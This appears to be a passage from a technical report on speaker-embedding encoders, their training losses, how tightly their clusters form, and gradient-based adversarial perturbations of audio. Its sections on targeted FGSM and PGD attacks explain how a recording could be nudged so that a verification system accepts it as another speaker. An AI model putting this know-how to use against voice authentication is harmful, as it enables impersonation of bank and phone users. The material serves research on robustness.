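# Speaker Embedding Clusters and Adversarial Perturbation

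## What a speaker encoder does and what an adversarial perturbation is

Speaker recognition is the automatic identification of people by their voices. *Speaker Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Bai and Zhang, 2020) dates research on it to at least the 1960s. It is now used to help unlock phones and approve bank transactions. Most current systems use a speaker encoder, a neural network that turns a recording of speech into a fixed-length vector called a speaker embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of one person's recordings together and pushes those of different people apart, so that each speaker ends up with a cluster. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a recording, computed to move its embedding where an attacker wants it. Tight clusters with wide gaps between them would seem to make this hard.

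### From waveform to embedding

Three seconds of speech sampled at 16 kHz is a sequence of 48,000 numbers between −1 and 1. Most encoders first cut this waveform into short, overlapping frames and measure each frame's energy in a set of frequency bands. The bands are spaced on the mel scale, which roughly follows human pitch perception. *ReDimNet2* (Yakovlev and Okhotnikov, 2026) uses 25-millisecond frames that start every 10 milliseconds, and takes the logarithm of the energy in 80 bands. This turns three seconds of speech into a mel spectrogram of 298 frames by 80 bands.

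The network that follows usually has three parts, which Yin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSpeaker*, write as

$$\mathbf{H} = B(\mathbf{X}), \qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{utt}} = F(P(\mathbf{H})).$$

The backbone $B$ computes a feature vector for each frame of the spectrogram $\mathbf{X}$, using neighbouring frames as context. The pooling step $P$ condenses this sequence, however long, into a single vector, and the projection $F$ maps that vector to the embedding.

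Pooling can be a plain average over time. The encoder that Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck (2020), in *ECAPA-TDNN*, introduced does something more elaborate. It gives each frame $t$ a weight $\alpha_{t,c}$ for each feature channel $c$, with the weights of a channel summing to one, and computes a weighted mean and a weighted standard deviation:

$$\tilde{\mu}_c = \sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\, h_{t,c}, \qquad \tilde{\sigma}_c = \sqrt{\sum_t \alpha_{t,c}\, h_{t,c}^2 - \tilde{\mu}_c^2}.$$

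The encoder computes the weights from the recording, so one channel can draw mostly on vowels and another on consonants. A perturbation can therefore change both the features and how much each frame counts.

ECAPA-TDNN's last layer outputs a vector of 192 numbers, called an embedding. Dividing the embedding by its length puts it on a sphere of radius one, where only direction matters. To enrol a speaker, a system can embed several recordings and average the embeddings into a centroid. It then compares a new recording's embedding with the centroid by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

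The encoder reduces 48,000 samples to 192 numbers, so a huge number of different waveforms have nearly the same embedding. This is intended, because the encoder should discard the words, the room and the microphone. But the architecture does not ensure that the encoder and a human listener are sensitive to the same differences between waveforms. Every step, including the spectrogram, is differentiable, so anyone who has the weights can compute how the similarity responds to a change in each sample.

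### The encoder families

The d-vector, one of the earliest neural embeddings, appeared in 2014. Its network classified single frames by speaker, and averaging the last hidden layer over the recording gave the embedding. The x-vector network classifies whole utterances instead and includes statistical pooling as a layer. Its backbone is a time-delay neural network (TDNN), which convolves along the time axis, and ECAPA-TDNN refines this design. ResNet encoders, which come from image recognition, convolve over time and frequency together. CAM++ combines both kinds of convolution, and ReDimNet reshapes its features back and forth between the layouts they use. The largest encoders start from self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio without speaker labels. WavLM learned to predict masked stretches of speech by training on 94,000 hours of audio (*DiariZen Explained*, 2026). *Manifold-Constrained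 Residual Adaptation with Frame-Adaptive Layer Aggregation for Speaker Verification* (2026) freezes WavLM's weights and trains an ECAPA-TDNN on its output.

All of these except the d-vector and the original x-vector are still in use in 2026. Yin and colleagues use ECAPA-TDNN, CAM++, ResNet variants and ReDimNet as baselines. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (2026), an entry to a challenge on recognising speakers across languages, uses a 34-layer ResNet with a 256-dimensional embedding as its main encoder.

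### Verification and the equal error rate

Verification means deciding whether a recording comes from one claimed speaker. The system accepts the recording if its embedding's similarity to that speaker's centroid exceeds a threshold. It can wrongly accept an impostor (false acceptance) or reject the real speaker (false rejection).

Suppose ten recordings of the right speaker score 0.82, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52, 0.47 and 0.31, and ten recordings of other people score 0.43, 0.29, 0.24, 0.18, 0.15, 0.11, 0.07, 0.03, −0.02 and −0.08. A threshold of 0.5 accepts no impostors but rejects two genuine recordings. A threshold of 0.25 accepts every genuine recording but also two impostors. A threshold of 0.4 rejects one genuine recording in ten and accepts one impostor in ten, so the equal error rate (EER) is 10 per cent.

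The usual benchmark is VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube videos, mostly in English, with background noise and varied recording conditions. Researchers commonly train encoders on the VoxCeleb2 development set, which has 5,994 speakers, and test them on pairs of recordings from VoxCeleb1. LibriSpeech has about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks read by volunteers. VCTK has about 110 speakers of English with various accents, each reading some 400 sentences in a studio. Read speech recorded in steady conditions is easier to cluster than an interview recorded in a crowd, so results from the three collections are not directly comparable.

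Yakovlev and Okhotnikov give these error rates for full-length recordings from VoxCeleb1, with training on VoxCeleb2:

| Encoder | Parameters | EER, original test list | EER, hard test list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN (512 channels) | 6.2 million | 0.94% | 2.20% |
| CAM++ | 7.2 million | 0.71% | 1.66% |
| ResNet293 | 28.6 million | 0.53% | 1.30% |
| WavLM-based | 324 million | 0.52% | 1.34% |
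| W2V-BERT 2.0-based | 587 million | 0.38% | 1.06% |
| ReDimNet2-B6 | 12.3 million | 0.29% | 0.99% |

The original list has 37,611 pairs, so the best figure in the table corresponds to about 109 wrong decisions.

These numbers depend heavily on how much speech the encoder gets. In Yin and colleagues' tests, ReDimNet-B4 went from 0.57 per cent on full recordings to 1.62 per cent on two-second clips and 11.25 per cent on half-second clips. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran the public ReDimNet2-B6 weights on random four-second windows and got 1.60 per cent, compared with the published 0.29. They name the shorter window as a relevant cause but don't measure how much it contributes. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the smaller, older ReDimNet-B4 did about as well on clips half as long. Language matters as well. In the cross-language challenge entry,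 a WavLM-based encoder never got below 14.69 per cent, against 2.70 for the ResNet. How tightly a speaker's recordings cluster therefore depends on both the encoder and the recordings.

### Cells and caps

In speaker identification, the system decides which of several enrolled speakers is talking in a recording by choosing the one with the nearest centroid. Bai and Zhang distinguish closed-set identification, where the speaker must be enrolled, from open-set identification, where the system can also answer "none of them".

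Closed-set identification divides the whole sphere of embeddings into non-overlapping cells, one per speaker, so it assigns even a dog's bark to one of the speakers. Verification instead uses a round cap around each speaker's centroid, and the threshold alone sets the cap's size. A cosine threshold of 0.4 accepts every embedding within about 66 degrees of the centroid.

Two speakers' caps can overlap. If the centroids of speakers A and B are 84 degrees apart and each cap extends 66 degrees from its centroid, an embedding halfway between the centroids has a similarity of 0.74 to both. The system will accept that embedding as either speaker, depending on which one is claimed.

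As an embedding moves from A's centroid along the arc towards B's, it enters B's cap after 17.6 degrees, where its similarity to A is still 0.95. It crosses from A's cell into B's at 42 degrees and leaves A's cap only at 66.4 degrees. One pair of centroids thus gives three different boundary distances, so we can't judge security from the distance between clusters without specifying which decision the attacker wants to change.

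The threshold would have to be above 0.743 for the caps to separate, and a threshold that high would reject eight of the ten genuine recordings in the example.

The 66-degree cap covers a tiny part of the sphere. In 192 dimensions, nearly all directions are close to perpendicular to any given one, and a direction drawn uniformly at random falls inside the cap about four times in a billion. Real embeddings are not uniformly distributed, but the figure gives a sense of why an attacker needs to move the embedding in a chosen direction rather than at random.

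### Perturbations and their budgets

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to a recording $x$ so that the encoder $f$ maps $x+\delta$ into a chosen region. The perturbation must stay inside a set $S$ of permitted changes. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this formulation standard for images. The size of $S$ is the perturbation budget, which audio researchers specify in several ways.

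The commonest is a limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to any single sample, the maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, no sample of a 16-bit recording moves by more than 32 of its 65,536 levels. The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, limits the total instead, so a perturbation may be large in a few places if it is small elsewhere. A change of 0.001 to all 48,000 samples has a Euclidean norm of 0.22. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the recording with that of the perturbation:

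$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \ \text{decibels}.$$

A higher signal-to-noise ratio means a fainter perturbation. The perturbation just described has a ratio of 34 decibels when the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.05. In a quiet recording with a level of 0.01, the ratio falls to 20 decibels and the perturbation is far easier to hear.

A budget also sets only the maximum change, and an attack may use less. Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, measured the average signal-to-noise ratio of several attacks across a range of maximum-change budgets. Perturbations from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, were about 30 decibels fainter than those from the gradient methods described below, which tend to use the whole budget. Two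 experiments with the same $\varepsilon$ may therefore differ greatly in what a listener would notice. None of these measures captures audibility either, because a hiss that is inaudible under a loud vowel is easy to hear in a pause.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the system no longer recognises the true speaker, while a targeted attack must make the system recognise the speaker as one particular person. Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*, call targeted attacks more demanding because the attacker has to reach a specific place rather than cross any boundary. That holds for identification, where every targeted success is also an untargeted one, but it is less clear for verification. In the example of A and B, being accepted as B took a move of 17.6 degrees in the right direction, while being rejected as A took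 66.4 degrees.

The attacker's access to the encoder matters as much as their aim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's weights and can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither and must either use the system's responses or compute the perturbation on another encoder and hope that it transfers. Kamel and colleagues reserve "black-box" for systems that return only accept or reject, and use "grey-box" when the attacker also sees scores. This report uses "black-box" for both.

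### Following the gradient

The simplest white-box method is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the gradient $g$ of an objective, such as the similarity to B's centroid, with respect to every sample, then shifts each sample by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the objective. To a first approximation, shifts $\delta_i$ change the similarity by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$. If no shift may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size, this sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$, and it then equals $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the same rationale for using the sign. With random signs, most of the terms cancel. Over 48,000 samples, the aligned perturbation can have up to 219 times the typical effect of random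 noise of equal size, so an encoder that is robust to hiss may still fail against a perturbation that is no louder.

The approximation holds only near $x$, so one big step often overshoots. Projected gradient descent takes many small ones. The attacker computes the gradient at the current recording, shifts each sample by a small step $\alpha$ according to its sign, pulls back any sample that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and repeats. With the similarity to B's centroid $c_B$ as the objective, the step of Mądry and colleagues reads

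$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Bigl(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\bigl(\nabla_{x} \cos(f(x^{t}), c_B)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the pulling back, which for audio also keeps every sample between −1 and 1. To drive a recording away from its own speaker A, the attacker puts $c_A$ for $c_B$ and a minus sign before $\alpha$. The fast gradient sign method is the case of a single step with $\alpha = \varepsilon$.

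Mądry and colleagues restarted this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final values of the objective were similar for each image. They conjectured that no other method that uses only gradients would do much better. Their conjecture is about image classifiers, and they acknowledged that the search might miss isolated perturbations that do more damage. A failed attack therefore does little to prove that a model is robust.

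### Natural recordings and chosen ones

A training loss arranges the embeddings of real recordings, and the equal error rate measures errors on other recordings of the same kind. Training can also include altered recordings. Desplanques and colleagues made six altered copies of every utterance, using background noise, reverberation, tempo changes and compression, but they did not choose these alterations to fool the encoder.

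The attacker can choose any perturbation within the budget. For a three-second recording in 16-bit audio, a budget of 0.001 allows up to 65 values for each of the 48,000 samples, so the number of permitted recordings has about 87,000 digits. Nearly all of them would sound like the original with a little hiss, and most would probably land close to it in embedding space, but the attacker needs only one that does not. Whether tight, well-separated clusters protect an encoder depends on whether the arrangement of natural recordings can be used to predict where that one can land and, if it can't, on what else determines this.

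## How training makes recordings of one speaker cluster

An encoder starts with random weights. Training embeds a batch of labelled recordings, computes a loss, which is a number that is high when the embeddings are badly arranged, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. An attacker uses the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and changes the recording. Some losses compare recordings with one another, while others make the network classify each recording as one of the training speakers.

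### Losses that compare recordings

The triplet loss takes three recordings at a time: an anchor $a$, another recording $p$ of the same speaker, and a recording $n$ of someone else. If $e$ denotes an embedding, the loss is

$$L = \max\bigl(0,\ \|e_a - e_p\|^2 - \|e_a - e_n\|^2 + m\bigr),$$

where $m$ is the training margin. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is two minus twice the cosine. Suppose $m$ is 0.2 and the anchor has a similarity of 0.8 to its own speaker's recording and 0.4 to the other. The squared distances are 0.4 and 1.2, the loss is zero, and the triplet no longer changes the encoder. If the second similarity were 0.75, the loss would be 0.1.

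Most random triplets soon become easy, so researchers have to select hard ones. But hard triplets can make training diverge if they come too early. *In defence of metric learning for speaker recognition* (Chung, Huh and colleagues, 2020) selects them only after 100 passes through the data, and then uses the hardest 1 per cent.

The prototypical loss compares a recording with centroids instead. From each speaker in the batch it sets one recording aside as a query $q$ and averages the others into a centroid $c$. For the query of speaker $j$,

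$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(-\|q_j - c_j\|^2)}{\sum_k \exp(-\|q_j - c_k\|^2)}.$$

The fraction is close to one when the query is much nearer to its own centroid than to any other. Each training step therefore simulates enrolment followed by identifying the query's speaker from among all the speakers in the batch. Chung and colleagues also introduced an angular version that replaces the distance with a scaled cosine similarity.

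The generalized end-to-end (GE2E) loss makes every recording a query. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized End-to-End Loss for Speaker Verification*, developed it at Google. A batch has $N$ speakers with $M$ recordings each, and $e_{ji}$ is the embedding of speaker $j$'s recording $i$. The loss compares every embedding with every centroid:

$$S_{ji,k} = w \cos(e_{ji}, c_k) + b.$$

The scale $w$ starts at 10 and the offset $b$ at −5, and training adjusts both along with the encoder. Wan and colleagues used 64 speakers with 10 recordings each in every training step, which gives 40,960 similarities per step.

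For the speaker's own centroid, the calculation leaves out the recording under test:

$$c_j^{(-i)} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m \ne i} e_{jm}.$$

When training compares a recording with its speaker's average embedding, it leaves that recording out of the average. Otherwise the recording would be compared partly with itself. If a speaker has two recordings whose embeddings are at right angles, their similarity to each other is zero, but each has a similarity of 0.71 to the average of both. Leaving out the recording being compared gives the correct value of zero. Wan and colleagues found that this made training more stable and helped to avoid trivial solutions.

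The softmax form of the loss for one recording is

$$L(e_{ji}) = -S_{ji,j} + \log \sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(S_{ji,k}).$$

For example, a recording in a batch of three speakers might have a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its own speaker's centroid and 0.4 and 0.1 to the other two. With a scale of 10 and an offset of −5, the scores are 3, −1 and −4, and the loss is $-3 + \log(e^{3} + e^{-1} + e^{-4})$, or about 0.019. The offset cancels out here because it shifts all the scores equally, but the scale has a large effect. With a scale of 10, the gradient pushes the embedding away from the nearer wrong centroid about 20 times as hard as from the farther one.

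The contrast form keeps only the nearest wrong centroid:

$$L(e_{ji}) = 1 - \sigma(S_{ji,j}) + \max_{k \ne j} \sigma(S_{ji,k}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The same recording now has a loss of 0.316, of which 0.269 comes from the wrong speaker at 0.4. Wan and colleagues got better results from the contrast form when everyone spoke the same phrase, and slightly better results from the softmax form when speakers could say anything.

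### Losses that classify the training speakers

A classification loss adds one more layer to the encoder during training, with a vector $W_j$ for each training speaker. These class vectors have the same number of dimensions as the embedding, and training adjusts them like any other weights. For a recording of speaker $y$ with embedding $e$, the plain softmax loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(W_y \cdot e + b_y)}{\sum_j \exp(W_j \cdot e + b_j)}.$$

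Once training is over, the extra layer is discarded.

The product $W_y \cdot e$ depends on the length of the embedding as well as its direction. Once the classifier gets a recording right, the network can therefore lower this loss by making the embedding longer, without turning it closer to its class vector. This doesn't help a verification system that compares angles. Scaling the embedding and the class vectors to length one prevents it, because each product is then the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between the embedding and class vector $j$.

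But cosines never exceed one, which limits how much probability the classifier can give the correct speaker. With VoxCeleb2's 5,994 training speakers, an embedding exactly on its class vector and at right angles to all the others would still have a loss of 7.7, hardly better than the 8.7 from guessing. Multiplying every cosine by a scale $s$ of 30 brings the loss below a billionth. A larger scale makes the probabilities sharper, but it can also make them over-confident when the embedding is unreliable, as *U3-xi* (2026) points out.

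Additive-margin softmax (AM-softmax) and additive-angular-margin softmax (AAM-softmax) then handicap the right speaker. AM-softmax, known in face recognition as CosFace, subtracts the training margin from the cosine:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j\ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}.$$

AAM-softmax, or ArcFace, adds it to the angle, replacing $\cos\theta_y - m$ with $\cos(\theta_y + m)$. An older relative, A-softmax, multiplies the angle instead.

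Suppose there are only two training speakers, and a recording has a cosine of 0.7 to its own class vector and 0.4 to the other. The classifier already assigns it to the right speaker. The table below compares the losses at a scale of 30 and a training margin of 0.2 (for AAM-softmax, 0.2 radians or 11.5 degrees). The last column shows how much the loss falls per unit increase in the recording's cosine to its own class vector.

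| Loss | Right speaker's cosine after the handicap | Loss | Pull towards the class vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on cosines, no training margin | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| AM-softmax | 0.50 | 0.049 | 1.42 |
| AAM-softmax | 0.54 | 0.013 | 0.46 |

Without a training margin, further training would barely move this recording's embedding. AM-softmax pulls on it 384 times as hard, and AAM-softmax 124 times, which makes the training clusters tight. If the other cosine stays at 0.4, the AM-softmax loss falls to 0.0001 only when the right cosine reaches 0.9, so the angle between the embedding and its class vector must shrink from 45.6 to 25.8 degrees. For AAM-softmax, it must shrink to 34.1 degrees.

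In *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification*, Koutsianos, Mošner and colleagues (2026) interpret the training margin as a prior probability. Since $e^{s(\cos\theta - m)}$ equals $e^{-sm}$ times $e^{s\cos\theta}$, AM-softmax behaves like an ordinary classifier that initially treats the right speaker as $e^{sm}$ times less likely than each of the others. With a scale of 32 and a training margin of 0.2, that is about 600 times, and the embedding has to be close enough to its class vector to overcome those odds. The margin only adds a penalty to an averaged loss, so training can finish with some recordings that never meet it.

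### Tightening clusters and spreading them out

Center loss addresses the within-speaker spread alone. In the form that Heo, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-end losses based on speaker basis vectors and all-speaker hard negative mining*, used, it penalises the squared distance from each embedding to a running centre of its speaker:

$$L_C = \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i \|e_i - c_{y_i}\|^2.$$

Center loss alone would be zero if every recording of every speaker had the same embedding, so researchers add it to a softmax loss, which keeps the speakers apart. Heo and colleagues got an equal error rate of 7.78 per cent with softmax and 6.55 per cent with center loss added. They then added a third term, the sum of the cosines between all pairs of class vectors, which pushes those vectors apart, and the rate fell to 5.96 per cent.

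The third term is useful because clusters can be tight without being far apart. In *A Study on Angular Based Embedding Learning for Text-independent Speaker Verification*, Chen, Ren and Xu (2019) measured how crowded the class vectors were by summing the squares of each vector's positive cosines with all the others, then averaging the sums. Plain softmax gave 25.8. A-softmax, which has a training margin, gave 39.3, so its class vectors were closer together even though the embeddings gathered more tightly around them. When they added this measure to the loss as a penalty, it fell to 22.8, and the error rate fell from 4.58 to 4.46 per cent.

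Other methods relax the demand for a single tight cluster. Sub-center training gives each speaker several class vectors. Ulgen, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Speaker Embeddings for Speech Generation*, compute a recording's similarity $s_{n,c}$ to each sub-centre $c$ of speaker $n$ and average these with weights that favour the most similar ones:

$$\tilde{s}_n = \sum_c \alpha_{n,c}\, s_{n,c}, \qquad \alpha_{n,c} = \frac{e^{s_{n,c}/T}}{\sum_k e^{s_{n,k}/T}}.$$

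AAM-softmax then treats $\tilde{s}_n$ as the cosine for that speaker, so a person's excited and tired recordings can gather in different places. Entrants to speaker recognition challenges had earlier used sub-centres to keep wrongly labelled recordings from pulling a speaker's main centre away. *The ReturnZero System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2022* (2022) uses only the sub-centre most similar to the recording. *Beijing ZKJ-NPU Speaker Verification System for VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge 2021* (2021) describes training with three sub-centres until the model does well and then going back to one.

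Ulgen and colleagues lowered ECAPA-TDNN's error rate on the extended VoxCeleb1 list from 1.46 to 1.15 per cent with ten sub-centres per speaker and $T = 1$. Their ratio of within-speaker to between-speaker variance rose from 0.66 to 0.82, which suggests that an encoder can become more accurate while its clusters become looser. But the ratio is an odd measure of looseness because it uses the variance of the distances to the centroids. If every recording lay exactly 40 degrees from its speaker's centroid, the within-speaker part would be zero.

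### Which losses give the lowest error rates

Older comparisons of the GE2E and softmax losses contradict one another, mostly because their conditions differ. In 2017, Wan and colleagues trained on 36 million recordings from 18,000 speakers in Google's logs and tested on 1,000 other speakers. The equal error rate was 3.55 per cent with GE2E and 4.06 per cent with plain softmax. Two years later, Heo and colleagues found the reverse, with 10.65 per cent for GE2E and 7.78 per cent for softmax. They attributed this to the batch, which could hold only 100 recordings, five from each of 20 speakers. A loss that compares recordings, such as GE2E, can separate a speaker only from the others in the batch, and 19 people picked from more than a thousand seldom include someone with a very similar voice.

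Adding a margin to the classification loss reduced errors. In *Margin Matters*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained the same x-vector network with four losses and got error rates of 3.27 per cent with plain softmax, 2.43 with A-softmax, 2.26 with AM-softmax and 2.24 with AAM-softmax.

Chung and colleagues ran a more careful comparison in 2020, using over 20,000 GPU-hours, with three runs for every setting and no altered copies of the recordings. On a small ResNet, plain softmax had an error rate of 6.46 per cent. With their best settings, the other losses ranged from 2.22 per cent for the angular prototypical loss to 2.71 for the triplet loss, with AAM-softmax and GE2E both at 2.37. They concluded that comparing recordings works better than classifying them. However, the classification losses used batches of 200 recordings, while the comparison losses used batches as large as the hardware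 could hold. On another ResNet, which has as many parameters but needs about twice the computation, they also tried batches of 200 for both kinds of loss. The angular prototypical loss then had an error rate of 2.37 per cent and AM-softmax 2.40, a difference well within the variation between runs.

The most complete recent comparison is by Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*. They trained five model configurations on VoxCeleb2 with seven losses, three times each. These are the average error rates on the original VoxCeleb1 list for six of the losses, in per cent:

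| Loss | Fast ResNet-34 | ECAPA-TDNN | ReDimNet-B2 | WavLM, frozen | WavLM, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on cosines | 2.82 | 2.10 | 1.82 | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| AM-softmax | 2.19 | 1.62 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| AAM-softmax | 2.18 | 1.47 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.61 |
| GE2E | 2.35 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| Prototypical | 2.39 | 1.92 | 1.46 | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| Angular prototypical | 2.35 | 1.47 | 1.15 | 1.42 | 1.09 |

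A training margin improves results for the classification losses in every column, but neither family of losses is best in all of them. Compared with AAM-softmax, the angular prototypical loss does clearly better on ReDimNet-B2, equally well on ECAPA-TDNN and worse on frozen WavLM.

Training losses with the same error rate can arrange speakers very differently. On ECAPA-TDNN, AAM-softmax spread the speakers' centroids over the equivalent of 74.5 equally used directions, and the angular prototypical loss spread them over 33. The same study compared the encoder's similarity scores with 13 listeners' ratings of how alike two different speakers sounded. The rank correlation was 0.11 for AAM-softmax and 0.41 for the angular prototypical loss. Error rate therefore doesn't show whether an encoder places people who sound alike close together, and AAM-softmax often places them no closer together than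 people who sound different.

Margin losses remain the standard choice. Koutsianos and colleagues proposed a variant that gives low-scoring speakers a probability of exactly zero, and tested it on pairs of the same gender and nationality. With the threshold set to accept one impostor in 10,000, their best encoder accepted 74.6 per cent of the genuine pairs, compared with 72.1 per cent for AAM-softmax. A threshold that strict shrinks each speaker's acceptance region, but it also rejects about a quarter of the genuine pairs.

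### Unstable gradients in AAM-softmax

AAM-softmax is sensitive to its settings. With a scale of 30 and a training margin of 0.3, Chung and colleagues' small ResNet ended up at 11.35 per cent. When they started with a training margin of 0.1 and raised it to 0.3 after 100 passes through the data, it reached 2.37 per cent.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of Angular Margins*, blame the way software computes the loss. The network produces a cosine $x$, and the software has to recover the angle with the arccosine before it can add the training margin. The result changes with $x$ at the rate

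$$\frac{d}{dx}\cos(\arccos x + m) = \cos m + \frac{x \sin m}{\sqrt{1 - x^2}},$$

which grows without limit as $x$ approaches one. With a training margin of 0.3, the rate is 1.35 at a cosine of 0.8, 3.0 at 0.99 and 22 at 0.9999. The better an embedding fits, the more violently the calculation can react.

They also argue that AAM-softmax gives hard examples too little weight. They compare a recording that scores 0.8 for both the right and the wrong speaker with one that scores 0.8 and 0.2, and find gradients of similar size. For softmax on cosines with no scale, the gradients are indeed similar, at 0.50 and 0.35. With a scale of 30, however, the second is about 30 million times smaller than the first, so the objection is much weaker at the usual settings.

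Their fix, ChebyAAM, replaces the exact function with a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, which closely approximates it over the whole range of cosines but has a bounded slope. A polynomial of degree 30 keeps the rate below 6.8 for a training margin of 0.3. On the original VoxCeleb1 list, the error rate fell from 0.90 to 0.85 per cent for ECAPA-TDNN and from 0.91 to 0.77 for CAM++, but rose very slightly for a ResNet. On CN-Celeb, a Chinese collection, ECAPA-TDNN's error rate fell from 8.02 to 7.11 per cent. The smaller gains may be chance, since changing the polynomial's degree from 10 to 20 raised ECAPA-TDNN's error rate from 0.78 to 0.89 per cent, about twice the size of its improvement over AAM-softmax.

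The diagnosis is also open to some doubt. As an embedding approaches its class vector, the cosine becomes less sensitive to further movement, changing at a rate of $\sin\theta$. The product of the two rates is $\sin(\theta + m)$, which never exceeds one. In exact arithmetic, the gradients reaching the encoder's weights would therefore not explode, and the trouble would come from multiplying a huge number by a tiny one with limited precision. The explanation also fits Chung and colleagues' failures poorly. Those failures happened when training started from random weights, when most cosines are near zero. A training margin of 0.3 caused no trouble later on, when many more embeddings were close to their class vectors.

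### What the losses leave open

None of these losses, with or without the fix, includes the quantity an attacker exploits. Training lowers an average over recordings $x$ and ordinary alterations $A$ such as added noise and reverberation, whereas the attacker looks for a maximum around a single recording:

$$\text{training: } \min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,A}\, L\bigl(f(A(x))\bigr), \qquad \text{attack: } \max_{\delta \in S}\ L\bigl(f(x+\delta)\bigr).$$

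Two encoders that produce the same embeddings for every training recording and every altered copy have the same loss, but the worst permitted perturbation might turn an embedding by one degree in one encoder and by 60 degrees in the other. The training margin doesn't distinguish them either, because it is an angle between an embedding and the class vectors. How much the waveform must change to turn an embedding by that angle depends on the encoder's local sensitivity, which isn't in any of the formulas above.

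Training on noisy copies discourages sensitivity slightly. But if random noise typically changes a three-second recording's similarity by 0.004, a perturbation of the same size aligned with the gradient could change it by up to 219 times as much, or 0.88. To limit that change to 0.1, training would have to reduce the effect of random noise to less than 0.0005. Ordinary recordings of one person differ by far more than that, so the reduction would barely lower the loss. Adversarial training instead includes the attacker's worst-case perturbation directly in the loss.

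The losses also apply only to speakers in the training set, while a deployed system usually has to tell apart people outside it. A new speaker has no class vector, and no term in the loss separates two new speakers. Training teaches the encoder to ignore whatever varies among one person's recordings and to use whatever distinguishes the training speakers. If two new speakers differ mainly in something that also varies among one person's recordings, the encoder will place them together, however wide the gaps between the training clusters. The prototypical and GE2E losses simulate the task of distinguishing new speakers by using a new selection of speakers in every batch, but all of those speakers come from the same training set.

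A low training loss can therefore be misleading. In *Speech2Phone*, a 2020 comparison of small speaker recognition models, a fully connected network reached 76.96 per cent accuracy on new speakers and a convolutional one 64.43 per cent. The paper suggests that the more elaborate networks had learned peculiarities of the training speakers. *Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026) reports a sharper contrast for networks that separate genuine from synthetic speech. The variance within the two classes was 0.01 to 0.57 times the variance between them on training recordings, but 3.8 to 16.5 times on evaluation recordings. Speaker encoders clearly generalize better, since the error rates of one or two per cent in the table above come from speakers absent from training. But those rates describe typical pairs of recordings, so the embeddings of some new speakers could still lie very close together.

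One remedy is to simulate unfamiliar speakers during training. *HyVox* (2026) describes a method in which some speakers in each batch have centroids and others, called "guests", do not. An extra loss term penalises guest embeddings that fall too close to a centroid. The guests still come from a fixed collection with 900 training speakers, so how well the model separates other speakers has to be measured.

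## What measurements of trained encoders show about their clusters

Researchers study how an encoder arranges speakers outside its training set by embedding unaltered recordings of them and comparing the distances between the embeddings. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers measure.

### Measures of spread and spacing

The ratio of within-speaker to between-speaker variance compares how far recordings scatter around their own centroid with how far the centroids scatter around their common mean. For $n$ embeddings $e_i$ from $S$ speakers with centroids $c_s$ and overall mean $\bar{c}$, it is

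$$\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|e_i - c_{y_i}\|^2}{\frac{1}{S}\sum_s \|c_s - \bar{c}\|^2}.$$

A ratio near zero means tight clusters with wide gaps. A ratio near one does not necessarily mean many errors, because only the scatter along the line between two centroids moves a recording from one towards the other. In a space of 192 dimensions, most of the scatter can lie in other directions.

The discriminability index, d-prime, uses similarity scores. It divides the difference between the mean same-speaker score and the mean different-speaker score by their typical spread:

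$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{same}} - \mu_{\text{diff}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_{\text{same}} + \sigma^2_{\text{diff}})/2}}.$$

The ten genuine and ten impostor scores that illustrated the equal error rate have means of 0.621 and 0.140 and a typical spread of 0.146, so d-prime is 3.3. If both sets followed bell curves of equal width, the equal error rate would be 5 per cent. The actual rate was 10 per cent because one genuine score was unusually low and one impostor score was unusually high. D-prime mostly averages out such outliers, but an attacker who can choose the recording would look for them.

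Effective dimensionality describes how many directions the encoder uses to spread speakers out. Chen and colleagues compute it from the variances $\lambda_i$ of the centroids along their principal directions:

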